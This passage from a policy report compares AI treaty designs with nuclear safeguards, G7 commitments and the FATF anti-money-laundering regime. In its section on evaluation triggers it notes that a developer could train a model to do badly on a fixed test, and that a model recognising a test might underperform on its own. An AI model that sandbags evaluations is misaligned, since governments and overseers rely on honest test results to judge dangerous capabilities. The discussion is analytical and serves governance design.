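The draft borrows heavily from nuclear arms control, especially the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, and leave seals and cameras that reveal whether anyone has moved it. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras. A chip treaty could copy this method closely, using registers of chips instead of accounts of uranium and plutonium.

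Nuclear inspectors also need help and can fail. The IAEA has relied on intelligence from member states to find undeclared nuclear activities. North Korea left the NPT, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

AI is harder to control than nuclear material in several ways. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA has long used 8 kilograms as its benchmark. The amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls as methods improve, so a fixed limit becomes too generous within a few years. Plutonium is also scarce, and stealing it leaves a shortfall in the inventory, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place.

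Inspectors can count and seal AI chips, as they can plutonium, but not models. However, most AI chips do ordinary commercial work, and the same chips can serve customers and train a banned model on the same day. Inspectors must therefore monitor what the chips are doing as well as where they are, without learning commercial or military secrets.

The politics also differ, because the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons without the full inspections that others accept, while in AI the countries that most need inspecting are the United States and China. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could monitor a former missile factory on the other's territory for 13 years. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections. Rivals can therefore accept intrusive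 checks, but START I took nine years to negotiate, and AI changes too quickly for negotiations that long.

### Evaluations as a treaty trigger

A treaty could also link consequences to the result of an evaluation. For example, countries could agree that if a model took over a particular simulated network in more than half of its attempts, its developer would have to warn the other parties and delay release until outsiders had tested its safeguards. This rule would target the danger more directly than a computing limit, because it would cover a small model that was good at hacking but not a huge model that could only translate.

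The MIRI draft contains a loose version of this idea. Its technical body could pause a training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", though the draft does not define "worrisome". The body could also test finished models to decide whether to change the computing limits. Other countries would receive at most a summary of the results, unless its head decided that sharing more might reduce the risk of human extinction.

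A precise trigger would be hard to apply. In AISI's testing, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to show whether its success rate was above or below a 50% limit. The same rate over 30 attempts, or nine successes, would be just enough to put the model below the limit with the usual 95% confidence.

Other problems would remain however many attempts the test allowed. Scores depend on the token budget, so the treaty would have to fix one, and with a low budget the test would miss dangerous models. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could also train its model to do badly on a fixed test, and a model that recognised the test might underperform without being instructed to.

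Rival governments would have good reason to suspect each other of this. Inspectors who count the same chips should get the same number, and can recount if they don't. But if honest teams get different scores from the same model, they would need to compare transcripts and perhaps examine the model itself, which a government would be reluctant to show a rival.

A treaty limit on AI capability could lead to disputes over measurement, as a limit on nuclear tests did. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic readings, and they argued about the accuracy of those estimates. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions, including at the test site. AI testers have no unit of capability comparable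 to the kiloton.

Evaluations would work best as a second step. A treaty could use the amount of computing used to train a model to decide whether it needs a test, as the AI Act does, and then add restrictions based on the results. A low score should not exempt a developer from the treaty's other rules, since tests are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out.

### A more modest treaty

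Countries could also agree to accept one another's evaluations. Each would test the models developed on its territory to a common standard and send the results to the others, which would promise not to demand a full set of tests of their own. Aviation works roughly like this. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's aircraft certificates if the certificates meet minimum international standards.

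Mutual recognition would suit countries such as Australia, where a parliamentary committee has suggested relying on tests by partner institutes. But the treaty would have to set rules for grading and token budgets, give partners the right to see transcripts when they doubt a result, and let a country refuse a model in an emergency.

It would also leave each country to judge its own companies, which has proved dangerous in aviation. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China and the EU grounded the model in March 2019 before the American regulator that had certified it did. A government that wants its AI companies to lead the world could be similarly slow to find fault with them.

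An international agency could reduce that problem by writing the standards and sending inspectors to check national evaluators. The inspectors might repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests. The UN institution that 20 countries and the European Commission requested in September 2026 could take this form.

| | MIRI draft | Mutual recognition | Standards and inspection agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Stop large training runs and some research | Test models at home to a common standard and share the results | Follow the agency's standards and accept its inspectors |
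| What outsiders check | Chips, data centres, training runs and researchers | Reports and, in a dispute, transcripts | National evaluators and a sample of their tests |
| Response to a violation | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Other countries stop accepting the evaluator's results | Public criticism or loss of recognition |
| Main weakness | The United States and China can each block inspections of their own sites | Governments judge their own companies | The agency needs access to models from a few powerful countries |

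The modest designs would require much less of governments, and members of the Network have already practised part of the work in their joint tests. The designs would not stop a determined country from building a dangerous model, but they could give other governments reliable warning of one, which no country outside the United States can count on now. Neither design would achieve much without American participation.

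### Where the United States and China stand

Neither the United States nor China is close to accepting limits on frontier models, although China supports stronger international rules. The two have made some narrow agreements, and Scher and colleagues note that in 2024 they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons.

President Trump and President Xi went a little further at their summit in Washington in September 2026, agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for all AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

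If an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid in the other, officials could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident, not an attack. But press accounts of the agreement mention no definition of an incident, no deadline for a warning and no exchange of test results. A government could keep quiet about an incident for weeks without clearly breaking the agreement.

Trump also made clear that he did not want the talks to lead to limits. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead of China and intended to stay there. He also did not want the two countries to open up their AI work to each other, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi was more cautious. He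 said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Scher and colleagues expect any strict treaty to begin with small steps. The early ones include secure channels between American and Chinese officials, advance notice of large training runs, and yearly confidential reports on each country's most important AI systems, including the location of data centres. These steps would require the openness that Trump rejected.

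## Voluntary commitments and treaties compared

A strict AI treaty is unlikely soon, so governments need to know how much they can achieve without one. Legal force matters, but a vague treaty may change less than a voluntary promise with a deadline. G7 members mostly keep their promises on AI, but these have been easy to keep. The G7's work against money laundering is better evidence of what voluntary rules can achieve, though it relies on pressure that AI developers do not yet face.

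### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes the legal strength of an international rule on three dimensions. Obligation is whether the rule is legally binding. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority a third party has to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

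An agreement can be strong on one of the three dimensions (obligation, precision and delegation) and weak on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an agreement between the Cold War blocs, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues rate the G7 low on all three dimensions.

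The table applies their scheme to four AI texts.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | None | Low, since developers decide what is "appropriate" | Low, since the OECD collects reports but does not check their content |
| Seoul commitments | None | Mixed, with a firm deadline for safety frameworks but thresholds that companies set themselves | None |
| Paris Call | None | Mixed, with some checkable promises but no deadlines | Very low, since it relies on whatever oversight national authorities already have |
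| Council of Europe convention | High for states that ratify it, once it is in force | Low, since it requires testing only "where appropriate" | Low, since its Conference of the Parties can make recommendations but has no inspectors |

The convention is the only one of the four that can bind a state, but breaches of it would be the hardest to prove because a government could meet its testing clause in so many ways. By contrast, a company that had published no safety framework by February 2025 had clearly broken its Seoul commitment.

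None of the four gives an outside body the power to decide whether commitments have been kept. The EU AI Act does, and it is fairly strong on all three dimensions, but it covers only models on the EU market.

The scheme describes the form of a rule, not its effects. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could test whether stronger legal form improves compliance. They do not assume that more law is always better.

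### How well G7 members keep their AI promises

The G7 Research Group, a volunteer network of scholars, students and professionals centred on the University of Toronto, has published annual compliance reports since 1996. It selects some of the promises from each summit and searches public sources for what each member did before the next summit. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial or unfinished work, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. The group then converts the average to a percentage scale on which −1 is 0%, 0 is 50% and +1 is 100%.

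In 2025, the G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives Japan and the United States a score of 0, and the other five countries and the EU +1. The average is +0.75, or 88%. A government that has only started work already gets 50%, so this figure does not mean that members kept 88% of the promise.

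The scores for AI are high. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92%, against 78% for all subjects since the G7 began. But the 92% comes from only four promises:

- to promote training for new jobs (2018, 75%)
- to keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice (2019, 100%)
- to rally partners around a "human centric approach" to AI before a conference (2021, 94%)
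- to have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process (2023, 100%)

A government could keep the last three commitments mostly by holding meetings, so their scores are weak evidence that it would keep a promise to delay a profitable model or share a secret test result.

A larger sample gives a lower average. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 332 promises on digital subjects, including AI and quantum computing. The group has assessed 22 of them, and Scott reports average compliance of 74%. Britain leads with 90%, followed by the EU with 88% and Canada with 86%. France, Germany and the United States each have 76%, Japan 71% and Italy 51%. The members' scores average about 77% rather than 74%, but this discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between Britain and Italy.

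Members did better on the six digital promises that the group assessed from the 2025 summit, averaging 91%. Two of the six concerned AI, and both were about expanding its use, in small firms and in energy systems. None of the 20 promises that the group assessed from that summit dealt with the risks of AI.

### What the scores leave out

Which promises the group chooses to score affects the results. It aims for a representative selection but may favour promises that members can keep within a year and that have left public evidence, according to the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Secret work between government evaluators would be hard to score. At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, leaders promised that their AI institutes would coordinate more closely to develop a shared understanding of risk management. This was probably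 their most relevant promise for model testing, but Kirton's table has no compliance score for any AI promise from that year.

A high score also does not show that the summit changed anything. Under the manual's rules, a government can comply by chance, and even a minister's speech repeating the promise counts as weak compliance. Analysts score what governments do and treat the results as a separate question, so a government could get full marks for funding a testing institute that never received a frontier model.

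High compliance may mean that governments promised what they already planned to do, a problem that affects treaties too. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was harder to keep because it had a deadline and required companies to produce something new. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework and two had published something related, which would score 65% on the G7 group's scale.

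The group also counts how many promises each summit made.

| Summit | Promises on AI | Promises that recognised risks |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 21 |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | Not counted |
| United States, 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | Not counted |
| Elmau, 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | Not counted |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Not counted |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 47 | 8 |
| Evian, 2026 | 0, apart from 10 on children's online safety | Not counted |

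The 2018 count of 21 promises about risk is generous, so the fall to eight is less dramatic than it looks. The 21 must include some of that year's promises on job training, women's careers in AI and help for small firms. None of the promises in the 2018 AI statement mentioned testing models for dangerous abilities.

The count for Evian is zero even though leaders asked finance and cyber officials to work on frontier models. That request was in their statement on economic growth, and *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) counts all 16 of the statement's promises under growth. Still, the leaders did not reaffirm any of their AI promises from the year before. Just before the summit, *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set* (Goheen and Van Nieuwstadt, 2026) listed a promise to cooperate on AI risk assessment and evaluation among the research group's goals for Evian, but the leaders made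 no such promise for frontier models.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 has built a much stronger system without a treaty in another field. In 1989 its members, the European Commission and eight other countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight the laundering of drug money. Its initial mandate was for one year, but it now sets the world's main rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and most countries belong to it or to one of its nine regional counterparts.

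The 40 Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are not legally binding. They cover, for example, how banks should identify customers and report suspicious payments. About once a decade, experts review each country's laws, visit to find out how well they work, and discuss a draft report with the government. All the members then debate the report before the FATF publishes it. In October 2025 members adopted reports on Belgium and Malaysia, the first two in a new round of reviews that puts more weight on results, according to the FATF (2025).

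The FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to fix the problems by set dates. In June 2026 the FATF (2026) added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia. In the worst cases, the FATF asks governments to make their banks restrict or end business with a country. It has made this request only for Iran and North Korea.

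The FATF cannot fine a country, so a listing matters only if others react to it. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that international banks moved money away from listed countries. Listing also significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism.

Other researchers doubt the financial effect of FATF blacklisting. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-examined the models behind that claim. In later work they found no significant link between listing and bank flows, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks can consult many other lists and buy detailed information on individual clients, so a general warning about a country may add little. But governments still fear being listed and change their laws to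 avoid it.

The newest evidence supports the view that grey-listing has a financial cost. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) used more frequent data, which can reveal changes around the date of a listing that annual figures hide. It found that grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that countries recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

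There is fairly good evidence that listing changes laws, and mixed evidence on how much it costs a country. The evidence on whether listing reduces crime is much weaker, and Lagarda and Verastegui did not measure that effect.

### What the AI channels lack

| FATF | Closest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendations that most countries have promised to follow | The Hiroshima code for developers and the Network's guidance for testers |
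| Experts who review each country's laws and practice | None, since the OECD does not check whether companies' reports are true |
| A public list of countries that fall short | None, although the OECD can remove a company from its list of participants |
| Banks that have legal and commercial reasons to react | None yet, although government buyers and large customers could react |

Governments could easily have copied the public list. In February 2025, Britain and South Korea, which had hosted the Seoul summit, could have named every signatory that had no safety framework. They would not have needed access to any model. Public buyers could then have asked those companies for an explanation before signing a contract.

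The FATF also took time to become strict. Its members at first rejected blacklists and did not start listing countries until 2000, 11 years after they founded it. The Hiroshima process is only three years old, so its weak checks do not prove that it will stay weak. But developers release new AI models every few months, so an 11-year wait or a once-a-decade review would be far too slow.

The comparison between an AI task force and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is weakest on power. The United States and Europe dominate international finance and wanted other countries to follow the FATF's rules. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an AI task force would have to put pressure on the two most powerful countries. Even the FATF has been accused of sparing rich jurisdictions. It had listed none of Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan, all leading suppliers of financial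 secrecy, according to Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide*.

The FATF also depends on binding national laws, which require banks to look more closely at risky customers and countries. A bank that ignores these laws can face penalties. Few laws give an AI company's customers a similar reason to care whether the company passed an outside test. FATF reviewers can also establish whether a country has made financing terrorism a crime, but an evaluator cannot be nearly as sure that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

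### The case for voluntary channels

Voluntary texts are quick to negotiate. The G7 finished the Hiroshima code about five months after launching the process, while the Council of Europe convention was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. But a quick agreement may have little effect. Many Seoul signatories, for example, missed their deadline. Negotiators can also move quickly because they leave the hardest questions open, such as how much risk is too much.

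Voluntary texts are also easier to revise when the science changes. For example, a treaty that had fixed the token budget from the Network's July 2025 tests would already need amending. States may promise more when they know they can correct a mistake.

But a treaty can leave some details open to later revision. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, countries can vote by special majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits bind all of them without further ratification. An AI treaty could let a technical body update test methods in a similar way. Easy revision also has a drawback, since it let Anthropic weaken its commitment to pause.

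Voluntary commitments can involve companies more easily than treaties can. Developers have the models, the computing power and many of the people who understand them, and they can start sharing information before any parliament has voted. However, a voluntary text does not bind companies that stay out, as Google and Meta did with the Paris Call. A treaty can reach reluctant companies if its member states pass laws to implement it.

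### The case for treaties

Treaties should survive changes of government better than voluntary commitments do. A state that wants to leave a treaty usually has to give notice, and any national law it passed to carry out the treaty remains until someone repeals it. By contrast, the G7's interest in AI risk has risen and fallen with its presidencies.

A treaty makes abandoning a commitment more visible and the consequences more serious, but it cannot make a determined government keep its promise. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after six months' notice, having accused Russia of breaking it. A party to the Council of Europe convention can leave with even less notice.

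Supporters of treaties also argue that only a binding agreement can give inspectors a right of entry. AISI had no such right when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it the model first. But a treaty gives inspectors that right only if negotiators write it in, and the Council of Europe's negotiators did not. Voluntary systems can also include real checks, as the FATF's country reviews and AISI's earlier tests show. These checks depend on continued consent, and that dependence matters most when the results are likely to be bad.

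The case for a treaty is strongest between rivals. Suppose the United States and China would each stop training more dangerous models if they were sure the other had stopped. Without that assurance, each has a reason to continue, because it could fall behind if it stopped alone. AI companies face the same problem when they consider a pause.

The assurance arguably comes from inspections rather than from treaty status, and rivals could agree to inspections in a non-binding text. However, each country would be admitting foreign inspectors to valuable data centres, and would want firm rules on what the inspectors could see, what they had to keep secret and what would follow from a violation. A treaty is a better place for those rules. Both countries would still have to want the inspections, and President Trump has rejected that kind of openness.

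### Whether voluntary promises lead to binding rules

*Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes binding and non-binding rules as alternatives, complements and antagonists. All three descriptions fit AI, since a government can choose a voluntary code instead of a law, use the code to prepare a law, or point to the code as a reason not to pass one.

Human rights law is a well-known case of voluntary commitments becoming binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was a statement of aims. Countries later made many of its principles binding through treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which did not enter into force until 1976.

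Ozone policy moved much faster, and the precise Montreal Protocol followed a vague convention after only two years. But that convention was already binding, so the ozone case is a closer precedent for adding a protocol to the Council of Europe's treaty than for turning the Paris Call into law. Rules also do not always get stronger. Abbott and colleagues note that the legal strength of the whaling regime stayed about the same, while international rules on exchange rates became weaker.

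Governments have so far used domestic laws rather than treaties to make voluntary AI commitments binding. California requires safety frameworks, and Australia plans to require independent evaluation. These laws can apply to companies that break a voluntary commitment or never make one, but only within each legislature's jurisdiction.

Voluntary commitments can also replace binding ones, for example if a party to the Council of Europe convention cites the Seoul commitments instead of passing a law. Companies may then have less reason to keep those commitments, because the threat of regulation is part of their incentive to do so.

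Governments can reduce this risk by writing voluntary promises that a legislature could later copy. The Seoul deadline for publishing a framework is a good model because it specifies who must do what and by when. The Paris Call's promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" is a poor one, because a legislature would still have to decide which models to test, who should test them and how much access the testers need.
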